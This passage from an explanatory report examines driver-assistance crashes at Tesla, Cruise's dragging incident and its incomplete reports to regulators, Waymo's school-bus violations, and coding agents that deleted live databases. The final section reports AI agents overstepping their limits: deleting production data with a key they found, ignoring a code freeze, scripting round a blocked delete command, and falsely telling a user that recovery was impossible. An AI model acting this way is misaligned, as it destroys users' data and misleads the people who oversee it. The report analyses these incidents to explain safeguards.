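| 5 to 10 seconds | 40 |
| 2 to 5 seconds | 42 |
| Less than 2 seconds | 8 |

In 59 of the 109 crashes, the driver could have seen the hazard for at least five seconds. A car at 70 mph covers more than 150 metres in that time. But in 135 incidents with usable records, 82 percent of drivers did not brake or braked less than a second before the crash.

These drivers had all satisfied Tesla's checks on their attention. NHTSA found the same pattern in every version of Tesla's hardware. These crashes show that a driver could pass the checks without being ready to act but, like Avride's crashes, they cannot show how often drivers stop watching.

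The accidental overrides had a different cause. If a driver turned the wheel hard enough, Autosteer switched off, but the cruise control kept the car moving at its set speed. Some drivers apparently did not realise that they now had to steer. Engineers call it mode confusion when a driver is not sure which functions are on. Of the 55 accidental-override crashes that investigators studied in detail, 43 happened less than five seconds after the override.

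### The "critical safety gap"

NHTSA concluded that Tesla had given Autopilot a lot of control over the car, with only weak checks on whether the driver was paying attention. It was easy to switch on and did much of the driving, which gave people confidence in it. The result was a "critical safety gap" between what drivers expected of the system and what it could do.

NHTSA found Tesla to be an outlier among manufacturers of Level 2 systems. In the other cars it tested, the system paused lane-keeping when the driver made a small steering correction, then resumed it. Autopilot resisted the correction and, if the driver persisted, turned Autosteer off. NHTSA thought this could discourage drivers from taking part in the driving. It also objected to the name "Autopilot", which may suggest that the driver is not in control, whereas competitors used words such as "assist". The agency did not measure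 how much the name influenced the drivers who crashed.

A better model would not necessarily close this gap, because drivers may become more complacent as the system's mistakes become rarer.

### Full Self-Driving in poor visibility

In mid-2021 Tesla began to remove radar from its driver-assistance systems and rely on cameras alone. Low sun, fog and dust can impair a camera's view, so Tesla added software meant to detect this and warn the driver. On 18 March 2026 NHTSA upgraded its investigation of that software to an engineering analysis, EA26002, which covers about 3.2 million cars. The upgrade could provide the basis for a recall, according to Transport Topics' *NHTSA Escalates Safety Probe of Tesla's 'Full Self-Driving'* (2026).

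NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) counts nine crashes, one of them fatal. In the crashes the agency had reviewed, the software either did not detect the poor visibility or gave no warning until just before impact. Tesla's answers to the agency showed crashes in which FSD had also lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

Tesla reported the fatal crash of 28 November 2023 to NHTSA in June 2024 and began to develop an update to the warning software a day later. According to Tesla's analysis, the update might have made a difference in three of the nine crashes. When NHTSA opened the engineering analysis, it did not yet know when Tesla had released the update or which cars had it. The agency suspects that there were more crashes of this kind, because gaps in Tesla's data made them hard to identify. It is examining six more recent incidents.

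A driver may notice fog or glare without knowing that the cameras no longer work well enough. Someone who lowers the sun visor may see the road clearly and assume that the cameras can too. The warning therefore matters even to an attentive driver. In a July letter to Tesla, *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), NHTSA asked why the company had changed the colour of one such alert from red to yellow in 2024 and removed its chime.

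NHTSA also asked for everything related to an internal Tesla document called "Radar Saves Us", and for details of the data used to train two versions of the warning software. The request for training data implies that the warning software is also machine-learned. If it judges visibility from the same cameras that FSD uses to drive, it can fail in the same conditions as FSD, so it isn't an independent safeguard as the Therac-20's circuits were.

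In the letter, Tesla is asked whether 15 listed public statements overstate what FSD can do. When a user asked whether it was possible to text while the car drove, Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, replied, "Depending on context of surrounding traffic, yes". He also shared a video of a driver making espresso and leaning back out of reach of the wheel. Tesla's website does state in a footnote that FSD requires active supervision.

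Tesla had until 23 September 2026 to answer eight of the questions, according to NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026). No recall or other outcome has followed so far.

FSD also makes mistakes in conditions other than poor visibility. In October 2025, after more than 50 reports of traffic violations, NHTSA opened a separate investigation into whether FSD correctly detects and responds to traffic signals, signs and lane markings (*Information Request ID PE25012-01*, 2025).

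### How a jury divided the responsibility

On 25 April 2019 George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S on Autopilot in Key Largo, Florida, when he dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The car went through an intersection at about 62 mph and hit an SUV parked on the shoulder. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon and seriously injured Dillon Angulo, who had both been standing beside the SUV.

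McGee settled with Angulo and Benavides's family, who also sued Tesla. In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami found Tesla 33 percent responsible. The award consisted of $42.6 million in compensation and $200 million in punitive damages (Stempel 2026, *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash*). More than four fifths of the money was meant as punishment, so the total is a poor measure of how much Tesla's design contributed to the crash. The 33 percent is a legal division of fault, not an estimate of how much harm a different design would have prevented.

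The plaintiffs argued that the car should have had three features:

- a limit on where drivers could use Autopilot, known as geofencing
- a camera to check that the driver was watching the road
- automatic braking for obstacles outside the car's lane

Judge Beth Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026, and Tesla appealed. The company argues that McGee alone was to blame and that carmakers "do not insure the world against harms caused by reckless drivers".

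Four business associations support Tesla in the *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026). They point out that McGee was pressing the accelerator and steering with one hand, which overrode the car's driver-assistance features. They also argue that the three missing features were not customary in 2019, and that Florida law judges a product by the knowledge available when the company made it. Braking for objects outside the lane might make a car stop for no reason and cause a rear-end collision. The associations warn that companies may offer no safety features if they have to pay such sums for offering one without several others.

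The attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia have asked the appeals court to overturn the verdict or at least cut the punitive damages to three times the compensation, according to 凤凰网's *Model S自动驾驶致路人死亡 特斯拉被判赔2.4亿美元！三州总检察长要求撤销判决* (2026). They too argue that excessive punitive damages discourage useful inventions.

Tesla's best argument is about the accelerator. A driver may have good reason to accelerate, and a car that brakes anyway takes control away from them, so automatic braking might not have saved Benavides. The same issue came up in July 2026, when the NTSB found that a driver in Texas had pressed the accelerator all the way down before his Tesla hit a house and killed a 76-year-old woman. Pressing the pedal had overridden the automated system, according to Law360's *Tesla Driver 'Overrode' Autopilot In Fatal Crash, NTSB Says*. Even if the system is reported to have been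 on at the time of a crash, it may not have been driving the car.

McGee's foot on the pedal matters less when judging whether geofencing would have helped. According to Tesla's recall report, the company designed Autosteer for controlled-access highways, which have no cross traffic, but the road in Key Largo had a stop sign. If Autosteer had not worked there, McGee would have had to steer the whole time and might not have reached for his phone. He might have done so anyway, as drivers of ordinary cars sometimes do. Customary practice in 2019 matters for Tesla's legal liability, but not for whether such a limit would have helped.

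The warning about innovation depends on whether Autopilot makes driving safer. EV inFocus' *Timetable for more affordable Tesla slips further* reported Tesla's statement that in late 2022 it recorded one crash per 4.85 million miles with Autopilot and one per 1.4 million without it. But the two figures cover different kinds of road, and Tesla learns mainly of crashes that set off an airbag or similar device.

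### Missed hazards and lapsed attention

In a typical frontal collision, the system did not respond to an obstacle and the driver was not watching. A correct response from the system would have prevented most of these collisions, as well as the crashes in fog and glare. It might not have prevented the Key Largo crash, because the driver was pressing the accelerator. Better object recognition would have made little difference in the crashes that followed accidental overrides, where the problem was a rule that turned off the steering but not the cruise control.

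Geofencing, a hard limit on where the system can be used, would have kept Autosteer off roads with cross traffic. A fatal crash happened on such a road in July 2023, when a Model Y on Autopilot hit a tractor-trailer turning across a rural highway in Warrenton, Virginia. An attentive driver could have seen the truck in time. Geofencing would not prevent a crash into a fire engine stopped on a motorway, because Autosteer is meant to be used there. In that case, the car would need a more reliable interlock that detects where the driver is looking and slows the car if the driver looks away for too long.

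An attentive driver could have prevented many of the frontal collisions, since five seconds is plenty of time to brake. Uber's safety driver also had enough time, but her lapse could at least be blamed on one person's conduct. That explanation is less convincing when the same pattern recurs in crashes across all of Tesla's models. Drivers are responsible for watching the road, but Tesla chose how much the car would do for them and how closely it would check on them. In poor visibility, drivers had a harder task because the car gave them little or no warning.

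As at Tempe, programmed automation as simple as cruise control could have caused many of these crashes. Machine learning contributed by making the car's mistakes hard to predict and by making the car good enough at ordinary driving that people could stop watching for long periods without anything going wrong.

### The recall and its results

On 12 December 2023 Tesla recalled all 2,031,220 cars in the United States with Autosteer. The company wrote that it did not agree with NHTSA's analysis but wanted to resolve the investigation. Its remedy was a software update, which cars received over the internet. NHTSA's *Information Request ID RQ24009* (2024) describes the changes:

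| Problem | Tesla's change | Limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Drivers do not notice that Autosteer is off | A new setting turns off the cruise control as well, so that the car slows noticeably | On cars already sold, owners have to choose the setting, and they can reverse it even while driving |
| Drivers use Autopilot off the highway | Stricter attention checks near traffic lights and signs | Autopilot still works on these roads |
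| Drivers stop watching just after switching Autopilot on | Closer monitoring in the first moments | Tesla later changed how sensitive this monitoring was |
| Drivers repeatedly ignore the road | A one-week suspension after three or five forced shutdowns, depending on whether the car has a cabin camera | The car first has to detect the inattention |
| Drivers overlook alerts | Larger text, placed higher on the screen | The new position applies only to the Model 3 and Model Y |

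Most of these measures try harder to keep the driver's attention. None of them confines Autosteer to the roads Tesla designed it for.

On the day it closed EA22002, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the recall had worked. NHTSA's *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024) cites 20 crashes of cars that already had the update, including crashes of all three types. In preliminary tests with the cabin camera covered, the agency could find no difference in when the old and new software began warning the driver. Transport Topics' *NHTSA Seeks Information From Tesla on Autopilot Fix* quotes Phil Koopman, who studies automated driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, as saying that Tesla had "tried to do the least possible remedy".

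Twenty crashes do not prove that the update was useless, since crashes may still have become less frequent. To check, NHTSA asked Tesla how far people had driven on Autopilot with and without the update. Nearly 99 percent of the cars had received the update by January 2026, according to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026), but that figure does not show whether the update reduced crashes.

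In September 2026 Raja Krishnamoorthi, a Democratic congressman, asked the government to act after NBC News found 43 videos that appeared to show people asleep in moving Teslas. Seventeen were from 2026, more than two years after the recall. Claims Journal's *House Democrat Urges US Action Over Sleeping Tesla Drivers* (2026) reports that he asked whether NHTSA had tested Tesla's safeguards with the camera blocked, or with drivers wearing sunglasses or hats to defeat it. The videos cannot show how common this is, but if they are genuine, each shows a car that kept driving while nobody was supervising it.

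European regulators had already approved FSD by then, based on a safety file that Tesla asked to keep sealed, according to Popa (2026), in *Lawmaker demands federal action after 43 Tesla drivers were filmed asleep*. Hill and Parkinson (2026), in *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*, identified three further deadly crashes in US federal filings that November, but redactions limit what the public can learn about them.

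## Driverless taxis: the Cruise dragging of 2023 and Waymo's school-bus violations

A driverless taxi has nobody behind the wheel to watch the road. Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors (GM), and Waymo, which belongs to Google's parent company Alphabet, both built Level 4 taxis, in which the software is also the fallback if something goes wrong. Remote assistance staff can see through the car's cameras and advise it from elsewhere, but they do not drive it.

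When something goes wrong, a driverless taxi's software tries to reach a "minimal risk condition". This usually means pulling over, because a car standing in a traffic lane can block an ambulance or cause another crash. Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, notes that nothing guarantees the risk is minimal, despite the name. On 2 October 2023, a Cruise taxi in San Francisco dragged an injured woman along the road while trying to reach this condition.

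### The collision

Cruise hired Exponent, an engineering consultancy, to find the technical cause. Cruise (2024) published a redacted version of Exponent's findings together with a law firm's report on how the company had dealt with regulators.

At about 9:29 p.m. the taxi, which had no passengers, was waiting at a red light next to a Nissan with a human driver. After the light turned green, a woman began to cross on the far side of the junction, against the pedestrian signal. She walked through the taxi's lane and stopped in the Nissan's lane because oncoming traffic blocked her way.

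| Seconds from the taxi's impact | Event |
|---|---|
| −7.9 | She steps into the road. The taxi's software predicts that she will clear its lane in time, and the taxi keeps accelerating. |
| −4.8 | The paths predicted for her and the Nissan now meet, but the software checks only for conflicts with the taxi's own path. |
| −2.9 | The Nissan hits her at about 22 mph without braking. |
| −0.78 | She lands in the taxi's lane, about 21 feet from the point where the taxi will hit her. |
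| −0.25 | The software commands the taxi to brake and steer right. |
| 0 | The taxi hits her at 18.6 mph, and a front wheel runs over her. |
| 1.78 | The taxi stops. |
| 1.83 | The taxi moves off with her underneath. |
| 5.8 | The wheels are turning at different speeds, and the software begins another stop. |
| 8.8 | The taxi comes to rest. |

The taxi dragged her about 20 feet at up to 7.7 mph. The Nissan's driver fled.

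Exponent concluded that a reasonable human driver would probably have hit her too, and that the taxi might have hit her even if it had reacted when the Nissan struck her. The second conclusion is hard to reconcile with Exponent's calculation that braking 0.78 seconds before impact would have avoided contact, since the Nissan had struck her two seconds before that. But she landed in the taxi's lane 0.78 seconds before impact, so the taxi would have had to brake instantly or anticipate the danger to avoid her completely.

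Koopman argues that the taxi should have anticipated the danger, because a pedestrian had stopped in traffic one lane away. He also criticises it for accelerating from about 5.5 to 13.5 mph while she was still in its lane, which may have broken California's traffic law. A machine-learned component had correctly predicted that she would be out of the way, but as a result the taxi was going faster when something unexpected happened.

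### Why the taxi moved again

After a collision, Cruise's software either kept the car where it was or made it pull over. According to Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023), this depended on what the car had hit, where on the car the impact was and how severe it seemed. The car should have made an emergency stop after hitting the woman head-on, but two errors caused it to pull over instead.

The first concerned her position. Just before impact, she was so low and close that the taxi's body hid most of her from its lidar sensors. They detected only a raised leg, bent towards the next lane. The software therefore located her beside the taxi and recorded a side impact, to which it responded by stopping in the outermost lane.

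The taxi was already in that lane, so it should have stayed where it was. But the edge of the lane was in the wrong place on its map, and the software did not accept its location as a place to stop. With a correct map, the taxi would apparently have stayed still despite the mistake about the impact.

Exponent found no broken sensor or software fault that could have contributed. The software also no longer classified the object as a pedestrian, but this did not affect its response to the collision, because it treated any unidentified object as a possible person. Better pedestrian recognition would not have prevented the dragging unless the software had also located the pedestrian correctly.

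Remote staff in Arizona connected to the taxi within five seconds of the impact. One of them later recalled seeing the "ped flung onto hood of AV" and hearing the bumps, and another saw that the car was already pulling over. But the taxi had started moving again a twentieth of a second after stopping, too soon for any remote operator to intervene. A driver in the car probably could have intervened, since Exponent thought any attentive driver would have noticed the impact and checked before moving.

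A hard limit could have given the staff time by keeping the car still after it hit anything that might be a person, until someone had looked at the scene and released it. Koopman recommends a brief wait of this kind. He suspects that Cruise preferred quick pullovers because its stranded taxis had repeatedly blocked streets and drawn public criticism. But a rule that applies only after collisions would rarely hold up traffic.

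Programmed automation without machine learning could also have dragged the victim. The choice of manoeuvre appears to have followed fixed rules, and a car that follows a rule to pull over after a side impact can drag someone if its sensors misjudge where the person is.

Cruise recalled the software on 950 vehicles in November 2023. It said the updated software would have kept the taxi still, and estimated that without the update a similar collision with a risk of serious injury could occur once every 10 million to 100 million miles. Cruise's cars had driven just over five million miles in total, so the company could not have counted on road experience to reveal the flaw. A fleet driving two million miles a week, roughly what Waymo's cars were driving two years later, would have such a collision every 5 to 50 weeks.

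The update went only to test cars with safety drivers. According to NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2025), Cruise had stopped operating by the time the agency closed its inquiry in January 2025. The update was therefore never used in the conditions it was meant for.

### What Cruise told regulators

A bystander called the emergency services, and there is no sign that Cruise did. A contractor who reached the scene saw blood and skin on the road two to three car lengths behind the taxi and photographed the trail. Cruise nevertheless at first classified the crash as minor. Its managers spent much of the night trying to correct news reports that blamed the taxi and left out the Nissan, and showed journalists a video that ended before the dragging.

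At 3:45 a.m. an engineer told colleagues in a company chat channel that the taxi had moved with the woman underneath. More than 100 employees knew about it before Cruise met regulators later that morning. Cruise planned to play the full video and answer any questions. A poor internet connection interrupted the video in the meetings with NHTSA, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) and the mayor's office, and nobody from Cruise mentioned the dragging. Officials from the city's transport, police and fire departments saw the whole video only that afternoon, and they asked about it.

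Cruise sent NHTSA the full video the same day, but its written report left out the dragging, although the form required details of what happened after the crash. A second report ten days after the accident also left it out.

The dragging revealed the defect. Without it, the accident involved only a careless driver who threw a pedestrian in front of a taxi that braked hard. In Leveson's terms, regulators are controllers who depend on feedback, and Cruise withheld the feedback they most needed. The DMV learned of the dragging from another agency and suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October. Cruise stopped its driverless cars everywhere two days later, so taxis with the same flaw had remained in service for more than three weeks. Cruise estimated that a repeat in that time was unlikely, but regulators could not assess the risk until they learned of the dragging.

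The law firm, Quinn Emanuel, blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators. It found that the evidence did not establish an intention to mislead. But it was working for Cruise and GM, and it did not interview the regulators. Smith (2024) notes that its report also does not cover GM's internal discussions.

Cruise later accepted responsibility for a criminal charge of giving NHTSA a false record, intending to impede, obstruct or influence its investigation. The company agreed to pay $500,000, and prosecutors deferred the case for three years, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office's *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*. By then Cruise's chief executive had resigned and the company had cut 24 percent of its staff.

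### Waymo and stopped school buses

On 22 September 2025 a Waymo car in Atlanta approached a school bus from a side street. The bus had its red lights flashing and its stop arm out, so other vehicles had to wait. The car stopped, then drove around the front of the bus and past its left side while children were getting off. NHTSA opened an inquiry on 17 October after seeing a media report. The agency considered earlier incidents of the same kind likely, given how many miles Waymo's cars were driving (*ODI Resume* for PE25013, 2025).

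Waymo traced the behaviour to two parts of its software that had not caused it before, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). One was an existing feature that kept cars from holding up priority vehicles, including school buses. The other was the method for predicting what other road users would do, which Waymo changed in a release dated 20 August. After the change, the software sometimes calculated that a car waiting for a school bus was in the bus's way, and the existing feature made the car drive on. As at Knight Capital, a change in one part of the software made an old function harmful.

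Waymo developed a software fix in October and installed it on all affected cars between 5 and 17 November. It made the cars prioritize waiting for a school bus over keeping out of its way. Waymo filed a recall of 3,067 vehicles in December, but the cars already had the update. Waymo knew of 12 traffic citations and no collisions connected with the fault.

The school district in Austin, Texas, counted more violations. It had documented 19 and asked Waymo to stop driving when school buses pick up and drop off children, according to *School Bus Follow Up Austin* (Topka, 2025), an email to the company from NHTSA's head of defect investigations. In one case, a car stopped briefly and then drove on while a student was crossing the street.

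Pausing service at those times would have been a hard limit that worked regardless of what was wrong with the software. Waymo refused, saying its update had already made its cars better than human drivers around school buses, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing*. But the district reported five more violations in November, after Waymo said it had updated the software.

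### The wrong answer of 12 January 2026

One of the later violations had a different cause. The NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives a preliminary account of what happened in Austin at about 7:55 a.m. on 12 January 2026:

1. A school bus stopped on a street with two lanes in each direction and a turning lane. Children were boarding, the red lights were flashing, and two stop arms were out.
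2. A Waymo car with nobody inside, coming the other way, stopped for the bus. It was the first vehicle to do so.
3. Three vehicles passed the bus in the lane beside it.
4. The Waymo car sent a question to remote assistance: "is this a school bus with active signals?"
5. Another vehicle passed, going in the same direction as the Waymo car.
6. A remote agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No".
7. The Waymo car drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out, and the vehicle behind followed.

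There was no crash. The software had stopped the car correctly, but the car started moving again because a person made a mistake. The November update could not have prevented this, because it addressed cases in which the software itself ended a correct stop too early.

The NTSB has not yet determined why the agent answered "No" in daylight and clear weather. Referring a doubtful case to a person makes a car safer only if the person is more likely to be right than the software. The agent was in another state and had to answer a yes-or-no question about a scene that a driver in the car would have watched develop.

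A wrong "no" is also much more dangerous than a wrong "yes", because it sends the car past a bus that children are boarding instead of making it wait a little longer. Waymo could allow for this by requiring a second agent to agree before the car moves, or by keeping the car still as long as its own software estimates that active signals are reasonably likely. Either measure would limit the agent's authority and would sometimes leave a car waiting behind a parked bus for no reason. Engineering standards define remote assistance as information or advice, but in this case the agent's "no" was enough to override a safe stop.

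Five of the six vehicles that passed the bus had human drivers, which makes the Waymo car look less unusual. But the NTSB did not report how many drivers waited, so the episode cannot show whether human drivers or Waymo's cars break the rule more often. Koopman reports in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents* that only about 2 percent of drivers caught by Austin's bus cameras offend again. A fine teaches only the driver who receives it, while Waymo's cars share their software and procedures, so all of them can repeat a mistake until the company changes something.

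### The San Francisco power cut

Remote assistance can also fail when too many cars need it at once. On 20 December 2025 a power cut affected up to 130,000 customers in San Francisco and knocked out traffic lights. Waymo's cars are meant to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where vehicles stop and take turns. They crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025). But the cars sometimes requested confirmation from remote staff before crossing, and a surge in these requests led to a backlog. Cars waiting for an answer added to the traffic jams. Bloomberg Government's *Waymos Froze, Blocked Traffic During San Francisco Power Outage* (2025) describes some standing in the middle of the street with their hazard lights flashing.

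A queue like this can grow quickly. If the staff can answer 20 requests a minute and 30 arrive, 300 will be waiting after half an hour, and a new one will take 15 minutes to reach the front. A team that is large enough on an ordinary day may be far too small when an event affects every car in a city. Amazon's cloud had a similar problem two months earlier, when its software had to renew a huge number of server leases at once.

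The power cut also disrupted mobile networks, which driverless cars use to reach remote staff. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) warns about hundreds of stationary robotaxis in an earthquake, flood or fire. In San Francisco, some of the stopped cars blocked one another. Stanford's Center for Internet and Society observed that clearing such a jam could require moving particular cars first, which is difficult if remote staff deal with each car separately. Stopping to wait for advice may be safe for one car but becomes hazardous when many cars do it on the same streets.

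Waymo suspended its service during the power cut and brought the cars back to its depots in waves. It then began giving its cars information about regional power cuts so that they could cross dark junctions "more decisively". This should shorten the queue, but it also removes some of the human checks that Waymo had introduced as a precaution. The company could instead limit the number of cars on the road to what its staff can handle in an emergency, but it would then have fewer taxis on ordinary days.

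### Whether the school-bus repair held

On 6 November 2026 NHTSA opened a recall query, RQ26006, into 2,895 Waymo vehicles. Most of the school-bus incidents the agency had identified happened after the update was complete, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). NHTSA will examine whether the update was adequate and what caused the later incidents. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had "received no citations since March", as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026).

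NHTSA's finding shows that the violations continued after the update, but the update may still have made them less frequent. The faulty release had been in wide use for only about nine weeks before the update was complete. There have been up to four times as many school weeks since then, so most incidents could fall in that period even if they had become much less frequent. Waymo's fleet has also grown, which could have added incidents.

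To tell whether the rate fell, one would need to know how many stopped school buses Waymo's cars met before and after the update, and how many they passed illegally. Waymo's recall report does not give the number of encounters, and NHTSA's filing marks the total number of incidents as confidential. Without these figures, outsiders cannot check either Waymo's claim that its cars do better than human drivers or Koopman's rough estimate that they do perhaps ten times worse.

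The lack of citations since March is encouraging but limited evidence. The period includes the summer holidays, and a citation requires someone to record the violation. Austin's buses have cameras that do this, whereas reports from Atlanta have depended on witnesses. No collision with a child getting on or off a bus has come to light. (A Waymo car did hit a child who ran out from behind a parked SUV near a school in Santa Monica in January 2026, causing minor injuries, according to NHTSA (2026).)

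### Why such a repair is hard to verify

An engineer can read the rule that Waymo corrected and confirm that waiting for a school bus now comes first. But the rule works only if the software recognises the bus and its signals, which it has to learn from examples. A stop sign on a bus means something different from one on a post or in a crossing guard's hand. Koopman would expect trouble with such rare and unusual rules in a system that uses end-to-end machine learning, in which training shapes the whole path from sensor data to driving commands. He does not claim that this caused Waymo's violations, and Waymo has not said whether the prediction method it changed in August was learned, as Cruise's was.

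Rare errors also require a lot of testing. If a car wrongly passes one stopped bus in 1,000, it has about a 5 percent chance of getting through 3,000 encounters without a mistake (0.999 multiplied by itself 3,000 times is about 0.05). Testers would therefore need about 3,000 correct stops in a row to be fairly confident that the error rate was below one in 1,000. The encounters would also have to vary, because testers would learn little about how the car handles a bus seen from a side street from 3,000 stops on a straight road in daylight. To be equally confident about a flaw like the one in Cruise's taxis, they would need 30 million to 300 million miles without an accident.

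Every change to the software weakens the safety evidence from earlier versions. Waymo's cars had driven 100 million miles by July 2025, and the following month Waymo released the software that made them drive past stopped school buses. Simulations can replay old encounters with each new version, but Waymo discovered this fault only after its cars had passed buses on public roads.

On 30 November 2026 Waymo issued two more recalls, each covering all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). One was for vehicles entering closed motorway lanes, and the other was for vehicles failing to stay stopped when a police officer signalled by hand.

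## Coding agents with access to live systems

A coding agent can act on any computer system for which it has a valid key. Between July 2025 and April 2026, coding agents deleted three live databases in separate accidents, and a coding agent was also involved in a service interruption at Amazon. Nobody was hurt, and the databases' owners eventually got their data back.

### How a coding agent acts

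A language model only produces text, so a coding agent needs a second program to turn some of that text into actions. Developers call this program a harness. The two work in a loop:

1. The harness gives the model the task, its standing instructions and some of the project's files.
2. The model requests an action, such as opening a file or running a command.
3. The harness carries out the request, usually with the same rights as the person who started the agent.
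4. The harness adds the result, including any error message, to the text the model receives, and the model requests the next action.

In Leveson's terms, the model is the controller, and its feedback is the text the harness returns. If that text doesn't show that a storage volume belongs to the live system, the model has to check or guess.

The agent can also use any credentials it finds. Programmers often keep keys in files on their computers so that their tools can use them. An agent searching those files for a way around an error can find a key meant for another job and gain access without anyone deliberately granting it.

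### Instructions and permissions

A developer can write in an agent's prompt that it must not delete anything. This makes a deletion less likely, but the task, the code and the error messages also influence the model's output, and no other part of the system checks whether the model has followed the instruction. A separate program enforces permission settings, so if the agent's access key does not allow deletion, the server refuses any delete command the model sends.

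Instructions also leave gaps. According to Crane, the rule that the PocketOS agent quoted after the accident prohibited destructive commands in Git, a program that tracks versions of code, unless the user asked for them. The agent deleted a storage volume through the hosting company's interface, which the rule did not literally cover. A programmer would probably have understood that the rule's purpose applied to this deletion too.

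Blocking specific commands is a stronger safeguard than instructing an agent not to use them, but the agent may still be able to do the same thing another way. In Rootly's *Hey Claude, where's my database?*, Alexey Grigorev, who runs the online course community DataTalks.Club, recalls a social media post about an agent that was not allowed to use a standard command for deleting files, so it wrote a short script to delete them. This is only an anecdote, but it shows why Grigorev prefers to give agents no access to live data.

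Permission systems can also be faulty. Cursor, the code editor whose agent PocketOS used, has a "Plan Mode" that is supposed to keep the agent from changing anything until the user approves. Crane cites a case from December 2025 in which an agent deleted files and shut down running programs despite explicit instructions to stop. A member of Cursor's team acknowledged a critical bug in how Plan Mode enforced its limits.

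### The deletion at PocketOS

PocketOS was using Cursor with Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. The agent was working in a staging environment, a copy of the system for testing changes, when a login failed because the credentials did not match. It responded by sending a single request to delete a storage volume, using a key that PocketOS had created for adding and removing web addresses. The hosting company, Railway, checked that the key was valid and deleted the volume, which held the live database.

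Crane says PocketOS did not know that this key could delete data. He also says that Railway's keys cannot be restricted, but Abdelwahab, writing for Railway, lists keys restricted to one project or environment. Abdelwahab admits that the process for creating a key did not make the right choice obvious. The ordinary keys on his list are limited in where they work but not in what they can do there. A key for managing the live site's web addresses would probably have needed access to the live project, so restricting it to that project might not have protected the database.

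Published accounts of the accident conflict on several points:

- **The date.** The deletion took place on Friday 24 April 2026. Crane described it as "yesterday" in his post, and a copy of the post carries the date 26 April.
- **The 30 hours.** OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* describes a 30-hour outage. In Crane's post, this is how long he had waited for Railway to say whether it could recover the data. His customers were already working again by then, but with an old copy of the database.
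- **The backups.** Crane wrote that the deletion also erased the backups, because Railway kept them in the same volume, and that the newest one he could use was three months old. Abdelwahab says the backups only appeared to be gone and that Railway also keeps copies at another site in case of disasters.
- **The recovery.** Chandler (2026), in *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes Company’s Entire Database, Admits to Violating Guardrails*, reports that PocketOS had to rely on the three-month-old backup, but also quotes a Railway employee who says the company restored the data. According to PC Gamer's *Here we go again* (2026), Railway recovered a more recent backup after several days.

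The last two conflicts are mostly resolved if the old backup was a temporary measure. Abdelwahab says PocketOS got all its data back, but it is unclear from PC Gamer's wording whether the recovered backup included data from the final hours.

The loss was temporary, but on Saturday morning people arrived to collect rental cars and the rental companies had no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day helping his customers reconstruct bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. The Railway employee told Chandler that much of the delay happened because a support engineer thought a colleague was already handling the request.

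Railway's chief executive told Crane on the day of the accident that such a deletion "1000% shouldn't be possible". Yet Railway had documented that deletion through this interface was permanent. Another customer had lost a volume in this way on 13 April, and a Railway employee confirmed in the support thread *Postgress volume lost* that the 48-hour recovery period did not apply. The company therefore had enough information to see the danger, just as AECL had reports of earlier Therac-25 overdoses. Crane accepted that PocketOS should not have kept a key to its live system on that computer.

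### Replit and the false statement about recovery

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, a software investor, was building an app with an agent from Replit, an online programming service. He had declared a code freeze, a period in which nobody is supposed to change the software. He had told the agent to "always show all proposed changes before implementing", according to SFist (2025). The agent still deleted a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies, Fortune reported that month.

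The freeze was only an instruction. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, acknowledged that an agent doing development work had deleted data from the live production database, and said this should never have been possible.

The agent then falsely told Lemkin that Replit's rollback function, which returns a project to an earlier state, could not restore the database. This could have made the loss permanent, but he tried the rollback anyway and it worked, as his posts in LatestLY show. Replit's documentation stated that a rollback included database changes, according to The Stack. Lemkin told Fortune that he would now challenge such a statement instead of relying on it.

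Replit began separating development databases from production databases automatically. It also improved the rollback function and started work on a mode in which users can plan changes with the agent but the agent cannot alter their code. Separate databases protect live data even when an agent ignores a freeze, provided it cannot get a key to the production database.

### Why an agent's confession is not evidence of motive

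When their users questioned them, Replit's agent wrote that it had "panicked", and the PocketOS agent listed the principles it had violated. Headlines presented these explanations as confessions.

A model generates such an explanation like its other output, from patterns in its training data and the conversation so far. When an angry user asks why it deleted a database, an apology with a list of faults is a likely continuation. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* adds that agents can produce text that appeases the user. Breunig's *Proactivity Can Read as Sabotage* (2026) argues that a model's apology is not evidence of anything.

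Some statements in an agent's confession can still be useful because people can check them against the harness's records. Those records can show which command the agent sent and whether the prompt contained the rule it quoted, but not whether it "panicked". Replit's agent was wrong even about whether its user could restore the database, so its account of its own motives deserves little trust.

Researchers can study a model's internal activity instead of asking it for an explanation. In June 2026 Anthropic reported such an analysis of its model Mythos 5, which sometimes took reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goal. The analysis indicated that the model represented these actions as violations while carrying them out. This is better evidence than an apology, but it concerns a different model, so it does not establish what happened inside the agents at PocketOS or Replit.

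### DataTalks.Club and an approved command

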